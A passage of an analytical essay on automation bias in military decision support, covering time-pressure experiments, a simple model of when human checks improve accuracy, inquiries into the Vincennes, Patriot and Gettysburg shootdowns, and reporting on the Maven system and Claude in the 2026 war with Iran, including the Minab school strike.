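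A study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, had a similar result. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. An aid can therefore leave people less able to solve a problem than they would be alone.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to match missiles to missions and could ask the software for a complete plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the automated planner more often were about twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4).

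This is evidence of greater reliance, but not necessarily of automation bias. The planner's solutions always obeyed the fixed rules, such as using the right type of warhead, but were usually not the best available. Participants who faced the new orders also had to make a second plan, so they had more occasions to ask for help. Their overall scores did not fall significantly, perhaps because the software made up for the lost time.

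Some participants refused to use the planner. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as less than optimal, and thought they could do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues had the impression that these participants coped worst with the new orders, but did not test this statistically. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Software that people have to remember to consult may therefore go unused when it would help most.

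The best score under time pressure came from someone who accepted the automated plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. One person's success proves little, but it shows a realistic way to use 90 seconds, which was enough time to improve one part of the software's plan but not to make a better plan from scratch.

### Why a deadline makes people defer

People under time pressure work faster, concentrate on what seems most important and ignore the rest, according to research that Boussemart and colleagues cite. Someone checking advice in a hurry often ignores the independent evidence. With ten seconds to decide, a radar operator may skip the other sensors and look only at the confidence level beside the recommendation. The same software produces both, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

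People also tend to anchor on the first figure or option they see and adjust too little when they learn more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, tested this with and without time pressure. Under time pressure, automation bias seemed to become more severe but not more frequent. Participants moved further towards the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, and their performance fell more than the lack of time alone would explain. A planner anchored on the software's proposal might notice that it was too aggressive and still make only a small correction. A catch rate that counts only whether people changed the plan would not show that the correction was too small.

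Fear of blame is another plausible reason to defer. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) asks designers of military systems to treat accountability as a design issue. Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for overriding good advice as for following bad advice. To minimise expected blame, the officer should override only when at least 75% sure that the advice is wrong. But if following bad advice does twenty times as much harm as overriding good advice, minimising expected harm means overriding whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 5%. A short deadline makes this worse, because the officer has no time to gather the evidence that would take them from 40% sure the advice is wrong to a defensible 80%.

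None of the experiments above put participants at risk of blame, so they cannot show how strong this effect is. It could also work in the opposite direction. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. An officer who thinks this way might hesitate to approve a strike the software recommends, even if the recommendation is sound.

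Deferring more when time is short can also be the right choice. If an operator identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time given a minute but only 60% of the time given five seconds, and the software is right 85% of the time, the operator should rely on it more under the shorter deadline. Deference becomes a bias when people follow wrong advice despite having the means to detect the error.

There is less direct evidence on deadlines than the military debate might suggest. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the shorter deadline may not be the cause.

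### When a human check improves accuracy

A simple model shows how good a human check has to be. Let a be the share of the software's recommendations that are right, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. The accuracy of the software and the human together is

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term covers right recommendations that the human leaves alone, and the second covers wrong ones that the human corrects. Since the software alone has accuracy a, the human check improves on it only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

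If software is right 97% of the time, 30 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A person who catches half of those corrects 15 decisions, but would cancel that gain by wrongly overriding 15 of the 970 right recommendations. Checking therefore improves accuracy only if the person overrides fewer than about 1.5% of the right recommendations. If the software is right only 70% of the time, the same catch rate corrects 150 decisions, and the limit rises to about 21%.

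| Accuracy of software alone | Catch rate | False override rate | Accuracy with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 50% | 1% | 97.5% |
| 97% | 50% | 5% | 93.7% |
| 70% | 50% | 5% | 81.5% |
| 97% | 69% | 12% | 87.4% |
| 70% | 69% | 12% | 82.3% |

The last two rows use the rough estimates for the West Point cadets. At those rates, a cadet's checks would make decisions much more accurate if the software was right 70% of the time, but much less accurate if it was right 97% of the time, with a break-even point of about 85%. Even if the cadets' false override rate was really 5%, it would be more than twice the highest rate at which checking the 97% software would not reduce accuracy. Trained missile crews know their job far better than the cadets knew the aircraft and would probably override reliable software less often, so these figures are not a forecast for them.

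When a machine's recommendations are right 97% of the time, human checking improves accuracy only if the person is more than 32 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. When they are right 70% of the time, slightly more than twice as likely is enough. Telling a crew to be more sceptical may therefore do no good. If the crew rejects more of everything, it will catch more errors but also override more good advice, which is far more common.

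#### Counting the cost of each mistake

So far the model weights all mistakes equally. Suppose a missed machine error does twenty times as much harm as a false override, for example because the software has mistaken an airliner for a missile, while a wrongly rejected shot would only leave the target to another battery. The limit on false overrides at 97% accuracy then rises from 1.5% to about 31%. A crew with a 5% false override rate would reduce overall accuracy from 97% to 93.7% but cut the total harm from mistakes by more than 40%.

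In a mass attack, however, a mistaken veto could do more harm than a mistaken launch, because it could let a missile hit a city, while the launch might waste one interceptor. If a mistaken veto did twenty times as much harm as a missed machine error, the limit would fall below 0.1%, and almost any human veto would do more harm than good. The same crew could face both situations in one night, so a commander can't choose a suitable level of scepticism from the software's accuracy alone.

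#### What the model omits

The catch rate will probably fall as software improves. In a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a crew used to good advice catches only 20% of errors, the limit on false overrides at 97% accuracy falls to about 0.6%.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors people catch. If half of the software's errors are obvious, a crew could score 50% by catching all of those while missing every subtle one, such as the infrared weapon recommended for a cloudy day.

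The formula leaves out the time that checking takes. If software is right 97% of the time, a person who never rejects good advice and catches half of the bad advice raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Checking then does more harm than good if it makes more than about 1.5% of launches too late. Many decisions are also not simply right or wrong, since a person may replace a terrible plan with a mediocre one.

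The value of *a* also depends on the setting. The best DASH 3 tool's 97% applies to plans in a simulation, not missile alerts. In peacetime, when most alerts may be false, a person who rejected most of them could improve the results considerably.

### Remedies and the time they take

One common proposal is to make people record their own choice before they see the software's advice. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so they can't show whether it helps. They do show that it doesn't always work, because some participants still gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It might also increase false overrides, since people may become attached to their first answer. Rough figures for the cadets suggest that about half of those who started with a wrong answer still had one after receiving good advice.

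In those experiments, people took up to ten seconds to record their own answer before seeing the machine's advice. A crew with 100 seconds would have time to do that for a simple question, such as whether the track looks like a missile, but not for a whole plan. If ten missiles arrive together and the crew has ten seconds for each, recording an answer could take all of that time. The officers who decide how to divide interceptors among sites could record their answers at the start of a shift.

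Showing rival options may not prevent anchoring. Cummings and Guerlain's students had three rated options in front of them and still made more mistakes when the top one was wrong. All three ratings came from an algorithm that was missing a piece of intelligence. A rival plan is probably more useful if it comes from different software or different assumptions, although their experiment did not test this. Reading a rival plan takes perhaps 30 seconds, which is too long for a second shot. Leaving options unranked, as Cummings and Guerlain chose to do, encourages people to think for themselves but loses some of the speed that ranking provided.

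There is better evidence that people respond to information about reliability. The cadets gave more weight to advice from a source described as well tested. But the description did not predict accuracy, because chance determined which advice was right in the experiment. Displaying uncertainty could therefore improve decisions only if the displayed figure is well founded. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged users to verify advice independently, and that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Users can read a reliability label in a second or two, even in a fast engagement, but they usually don't have time for an explanation of how the software reached its answer.

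Training with deliberate errors would take no time during an attack. Instructors would insert wrong recommendations into an exercise and tell the crew afterwards which ones it had missed. Lyell and Coiera found that people make fewer errors of this kind when automation varies in accuracy, which indirectly supports the idea. However, research that Horowitz and Kahn cite indicates that seeing software fail can also make people distrust it when it is normally reliable, so instructors should count the correct recommendations the crew rejects as well as the wrong ones it catches.

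Deliberate errors would also make the catch rate measurable. With software that is right 97% of the time, a crew would have to check nearly 1,700 recommendations to see 50 natural errors. Instructors could insert 50 errors in far fewer recommendations, which would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. But a crew that sees errors often is likely to be more alert than it would be on an ordinary night, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high. To measure a false override rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point, instructors would need about 2,300 correct recommendations, more than all the cadets together received in Kahn and colleagues' experiment.

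Better interfaces may help where training falls short. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly explaining to existing users any upgrade that departs from them. Designers and trainers need to do this work before an engagement, because an operator with ten seconds to act should not have to work out what a red circle means in the new version.

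Forced pauses are the remedy least suited to a hypersonic attack. The experiments above did not compare people who had to pause with people who did not, so they provide no evidence that a pause would raise the catch rate. In a salvo of ten missiles, a ten-second pause would use up all the time available for each missile. A pause makes more sense before a planned strike, or before a commander allows the system to fire automatically.

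## What accident inquiries found about fast air defence

Inquiries into real shootdowns cover crews who, unlike the people in these experiments, believed they were under attack. Recorded data sometimes let investigators compare what a crew reported with what its equipment measured. The two best-documented cases went wrong in opposite ways. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread data that were mostly correct and destroyed an airliner. In 2003 a Patriot crew accepted its system's wrong classification and shot down a British aircraft.

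### Iran Air Flight 655, minute by minute

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a routine flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers turned the key to fire two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. His ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose team reconstructed the engagement largely from the ship's data tapes.

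The table gives distances in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 ft | Labelled the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | Sent the first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
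| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 ft | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Began, late in the minute, to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | Launched the first missile |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Hit the airliner |

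The hostile label came from standing orders, which applied it to every aircraft leaving Iran. An operator checked the airline timetable at his console, but the flight was 27 minutes late. Its departure time also looked suspicious because Iranian F-14s had begun patrols from the same airfield at 07:00 on each of the two previous days.

The F-14 report came from a misused instrument. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner was sending a type of code that both civil and military aircraft use. The ship's identification supervisor saw a different, purely military code, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the instrument's listening window did not follow the aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds.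 Fogarty thought unusual atmospheric conditions had probably carried the code to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's real code throughout.

Several people also thought they heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, although its staff denied doing so. The crew therefore seemed to have two sources for the identification. Another operator then put the label "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

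At about 06:51 an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators had concluded it was an airliner. They remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. Meanwhile one of the Vincennes's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell.

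Rogers heard correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed aircraft data, then reported over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, though his own display showed it climbing. He said he had used every gap on the circuit to mention the aircraft because he feared that the gun battle would make the officers forget it.

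#### Explaining the descent that never happened

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out distances that others took for heights, or confused the two on his display. Several witnesses remembered a height of 7,800 ft. The airliner fell through that height about half a minute after the missile hit it.

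Track numbers may also have been mixed up. Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number the Sides was using. A British ship then assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds. The cruiser's report after the shootdown gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but it had been about 383. Fogarty concluded that the tracks had not been confused, but the similarity between 445 and 448 knots leaves some doubt.

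The false reports may have come too late to affect the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that they began 20 to 30 seconds before it. The coordinator remembered no change of height until the airliner was 11 miles away, at about the moment Rogers turned the firing key. But Rogers and his air-warfare adviser both remembered hearing of the descent before then.

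### People, displays and expectations

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is more than twice the time ground radar leaves in the hypersonic example, but he spent much of it on the gunboats. He relied on the adviser beside him, an experienced officer who was also reporting on both fights to headquarters by radio. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of this adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

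Rogers had rearranged the watch to put his best air-warfare officer in the adviser's seat. That left a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have checked the reports, and Crist thought this meant the crew had lost a double check. The petty officer who reported the descent considered the less experienced officer weak and began to take the lead himself.

The displays made the mistake harder to spot. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its height in real time, so an officer had to look down at a console readout for it. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The controls were also awkward. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar, without success, because a colleague had not completed an earlier step. These problems took up attention during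 the last two minutes but did not cause the misidentification.

Over the preceding months, US crews had come to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. A crew could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was military, even though more than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf each week.

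Rogers listed 16 factors behind his decision. The ship's data contradicted two of them, that the aircraft was descending and that it was transmitting a military code. Many of the others fitted an airliner just as well as an attacker, including the aircraft's course towards the ship, its low height soon after take-off and its failure to answer warnings. The lack of radar emissions could have suggested that the aircraft was not an F-14, and was one reason Rogers held fire at 20 miles. However, F-14s can fly with their radars off.

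The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had used only the information in the ship's system, he might not have fired. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 ft could still have attacked and an attacker could send any code. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle.

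Under Crowe's argument, an aircraft counts as hostile until somebody proves otherwise, and airliner pilots who are not listening to the right frequency cannot supply that proof. He is right that no single reading could rule out an attack, but a correct height and code would at least have given the crew a reason to take the officer who suggested a commercial flight more seriously.

The tapes leave some questions open because they recorded which buttons many of the operators pressed, but not what Rogers or his adviser did at their consoles. Fogarty also had no access to the airliner's flight recorder, and he was an American officer investigating his own navy.

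In response to the findings, Crist said he would correct the guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran as assumed hostile. He also suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews. Crowe asked for clearer displays and for a senior air-warfare officer to confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the tactical picture just before firing.

### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

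In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On 22 March a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The crew's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

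The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known missile threat from Iraq.

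Two IFF failures removed the best chance of correcting the classification. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query, probably because its transponder had lost power. Some such power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft were meant to answer, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery.

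The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise general types of threat rather than false alarms. The board found that they had followed the rules of engagement, which were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But their display did not show that the classification was likely to change, and waiting would have been a serious risk if the target had been a real missile.

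On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Much less detail is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its classified report on Patriot. The summary covers two friendly aircraft, one of which had been classified as an attacking ballistic missile. That aircraft must be White's, since the other is the Tornado. The summary does not include the time available or what the Patriot crew could have done to stop the launch.

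The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for this war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If 1% of those flights had a dead transponder (an invented figure), 410 friendly flights would have been unable to answer an IFF query, or about 45 for each missile. A missing IFF reply would then be weak evidence of an attack, although the flight profile would also be evidence.

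Friendly fire can be very rare per flight and still make up a large share of engagements. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But if we count only those two aircraft and the nine missiles, 2 of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged, or 18%, were friendly.

By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was implementing recommendations to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to ensure that the cockpit warning worked for all types of failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems and more operator control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. The Board also noted that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

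### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser fired a second missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

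The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF was faulty and that the people on watch did not know. The data link through which friendly aircraft report their positions had been failing for days. The crew had limited radar coverage until shortly before the engagement because a helicopter was landing, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

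As well as equipment problems, the investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

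Like the Tornado, the jet had lost the protection of IFF. As on the Vincennes, useful information did not reach the captain in time. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives.

### What another approval would have added

Rogers's superior at headquarters also approved the attack on the airliner, on condition that the crew warned the aircraft first. The data link that would have shown him the air picture was not working, so he had no independent evidence and relied on voice reports from the Vincennes that he had no time to verify.

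A second person beside the Patriot crew would have had a similar problem, because they would have seen the same missile symbol and the same lack of an IFF reply. An officer at battalion headquarters who could see the wider movement of friendly aircraft might have recognised the Tornado, but the crew would have needed a working connection to headquarters and a question short enough to answer within a minute.

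Telling crews to trust their machines less would not solve both problems either. Less trust in the computer's classification might have kept the Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their system's record of height and code more. Crews cannot know at the time whether they are trusting the machine too much or too little.

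It is more useful to distinguish what a system measured from what a person or computer inferred. The radars appear to have tracked both aircraft correctly. The Patriot computer inferred "anti-radiation missile" from the Tornado's flight path and its lack of reply to identification signals. "F-14" was a human inference from a stray code, but once an operator had typed it into Aegis, it appeared on the same screen as the radar's measurements. An approving officer who could see the source of each label, and any evidence against it, would have a better chance of catching either error. On the Vincennes, the evidence against "F-14" could have been summarised as "climbing for seven minutes, civil code", which would have taken a few seconds to read.

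This would not help when the measurement is missing and nobody knows it is missing. The Gettysburg's crew needed the display to show that IFF was not working, because otherwise a friendly jet that appears not to respond looks the same as a missile, which cannot respond.

### The decisions nobody counts

The day before the Vincennes shootdown, the crew of the USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14, but there is no comparable reconstruction of what they saw and why they held fire. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions of Iraqi missiles and one probable success, but did not publish how often Patriot crews correctly refused to fire at something the computer had classified as hostile.

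Nobody can calculate what share of the Patriot computers' misclassifications the crews caught without knowing how many friendly aircraft the computers misclassified. The same three airmen would have died whether the computers misclassified two aircraft and the crews caught neither error, or misclassified 50 and the crews caught 48. The first result would suggest that human checks were worthless, while the second, a catch rate of 96%, would suggest that they were very good.

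The software in the older cases was also simpler than that in many current decision support systems. Investigators could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A machine-learning classifier might avoid that mistake, but if it made a new one, investigators would find it harder to identify the rule behind it. None of these crews was comparing ranked courses of action, so the inquiries provide little evidence about whether people notice when a good plan is missing from a list.

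Studying only wrongful launches can also make caution look better than it is. In January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that nobody fired an interceptor, and that the attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Someone who studied only this attack would tell crews to fire sooner, which is the opposite of the Tornado's lesson to wait for better identification.

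## What is known from recent wars

Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns could study recorded data or question the crews. Almost no such records are public for the recent wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, so a claim's reliability depends mostly on who made it. Official statements are fairly good evidence of how many targets a force hit, but weaker evidence of how well its software works. Unnamed officials may reveal what their superiors want to keep quiet, but outsiders can't check how much those officials saw firsthand. Named experts risk their reputations, though few have seen the classified records. Some widely repeated figures are only inferences. Officials and experts have also testified to Congress, but it is unclear whether any witness quoted here was under oath.

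### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes its three main functions as finding targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage. To find targets, Maven compares classified databases with open sources, which might include social media. Some of its models also detect objects in satellite images.

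Maven also routes targets to the people who decide on them. In a Palantir video posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software identifying possible targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The video is a demonstration published by the software's supplier and does not document what happened in Iran.

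Most of what is known about Maven's use in Iran comes from unnamed sources. Two people told The Washington Post, as quoted in Reece (2026), that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) attributes a similar account to senior American officials, who said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

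Accounts of Claude's role conflict. Defense One argues that Anthropic's language model is an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. It infers this partly from the work of the journalist Shashank Joshi and partly from the fact that much of Maven is older than any language model. But the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks (cited in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). CNN's unnamed sources also told Lyngaas that tools like Claude flagged potential targets.

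Both descriptions could be accurate. If an officer asks Claude for missile sites near the coast and Claude passes the request to an image-recognition model, one observer might say that Claude found the targets and another that it only fetched them. The difference matters after a mistake, because engineers would need to know which component to repair.

CSET reports an official claim that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps showed several years ago that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. Many of the people no longer needed presumably spent their time copying data between systems, but some may have been catching mistakes.

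### Where the figure of 1,000 targets came from

The figure comes from a Centcom fact sheet, quoted in *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* (2026), which listed "Targets Struck: Over 1,000" for the first 24 hours. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) also took the number from military fact sheets and statements. Neither article attributes the choice of those targets to AI.

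The Washington Post then linked the count to the software in a story reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). It opened by saying that the military had used its most advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets in a day. The same reporting credited Maven with suggesting only "hundreds" of targets, and it is unclear how many of those were among the 1,000. By 5 March, *Claude AI has selected over 1,000 targets in the US-Israeli war* (Blake, 2026) had presented the number of targets struck as the number Claude chose, which the passage in the Post does not support.

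Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Centcom before Admiral Cooper, has since said that the command built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He is a named source who knows the system well, but he helped build it, and his figure describes its capacity rather than its actual use.

An article in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, which is a day divided by 1,000 strikes. This assumes that people made the decisions one after another on the day of the attack. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets (IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). If 50 reviewers split 1,000 targets among themselves and spent 15 minutes on each target, each reviewer would need five hours.

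Some reviews may also have taken much less than 86 seconds. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to an unnamed source in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes with Maven. None of these sources gives the time anyone spent checking a single target.

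### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media at first reported at least 175 deaths. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

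Accounts of the timing also differ. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, while a father told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might explain the difference. If there were two strikes, it would matter whether anyone could have stopped the second, but there is no public evidence on this.

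#### An old database entry

The best-documented failure is in the target data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images that the Post and outside experts examined show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, and separate entrances by early 2016. Images show painted walls and a football pitch by 2018.

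The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. For this site, that was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff, one person familiar with the process told the Post. Bloomberg's sources said that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The site therefore stayed classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

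The evidence for this is stronger than for most wartime claims, because commercial satellite images support what the unnamed officials said. But it is still unclear exactly what the planners thought they were attacking. One person told the Post that someone had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

#### No public evidence of a wrong machine inference

According to Bloomberg's sources, the school site entered Maven with its old military classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Nobody has published evidence that the software introduced a separate error, such as an image-recognition model labelling the school a barracks.

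Given that classification, the recommendation may have followed correctly from the planners' priorities, since the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. But the origin of the "factory" label is unknown, so a machine error remains possible.

#### A failed human check

The officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, their overreliance is an example of automation bias.

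The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, leaving one person at Centcom where there had been ten. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews, which include mapping civilian buildings and looking for less dangerous ways to attack, were not compulsory but had become routine. Bloomberg notes that a review might not have caught this error.

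#### Whether AI contributed

The strongest evidence that AI contributed comes from unnamed officials directly involved in the investigation, who said that overreliance on it helped set the stage for the strike. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, because software can work as its maker intended and still contribute to a disaster if its users misunderstand what it does.

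A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades. People have made similar errors without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used faulty maps and databases. The entry for the Minab site also stayed wrong for about ten years, and people working at a slower pace had failed to correct it long before Maven recommended the target.

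Maven most likely passed on a human error, helped put the mistaken target on the first day's list and gave some staff false confidence in it. Better image recognition would not necessarily have prevented the strike. Connecting the analyst's 2019 notes to the main database might have helped more, because any program comparing the two would have found a contradiction. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and that the tool has caught some anomalies.

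The speed of the review also seems to have been a choice. The school was a fixed site, and the changes to it had been visible for years. If comparing each target with recent satellite images took ten minutes, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Bloomberg's sources blame the compressed timetable on the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack. The missiles may have had to arrive together to achieve surprise, but planners did not have to review the targets at the last minute.

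#### The unpublished report

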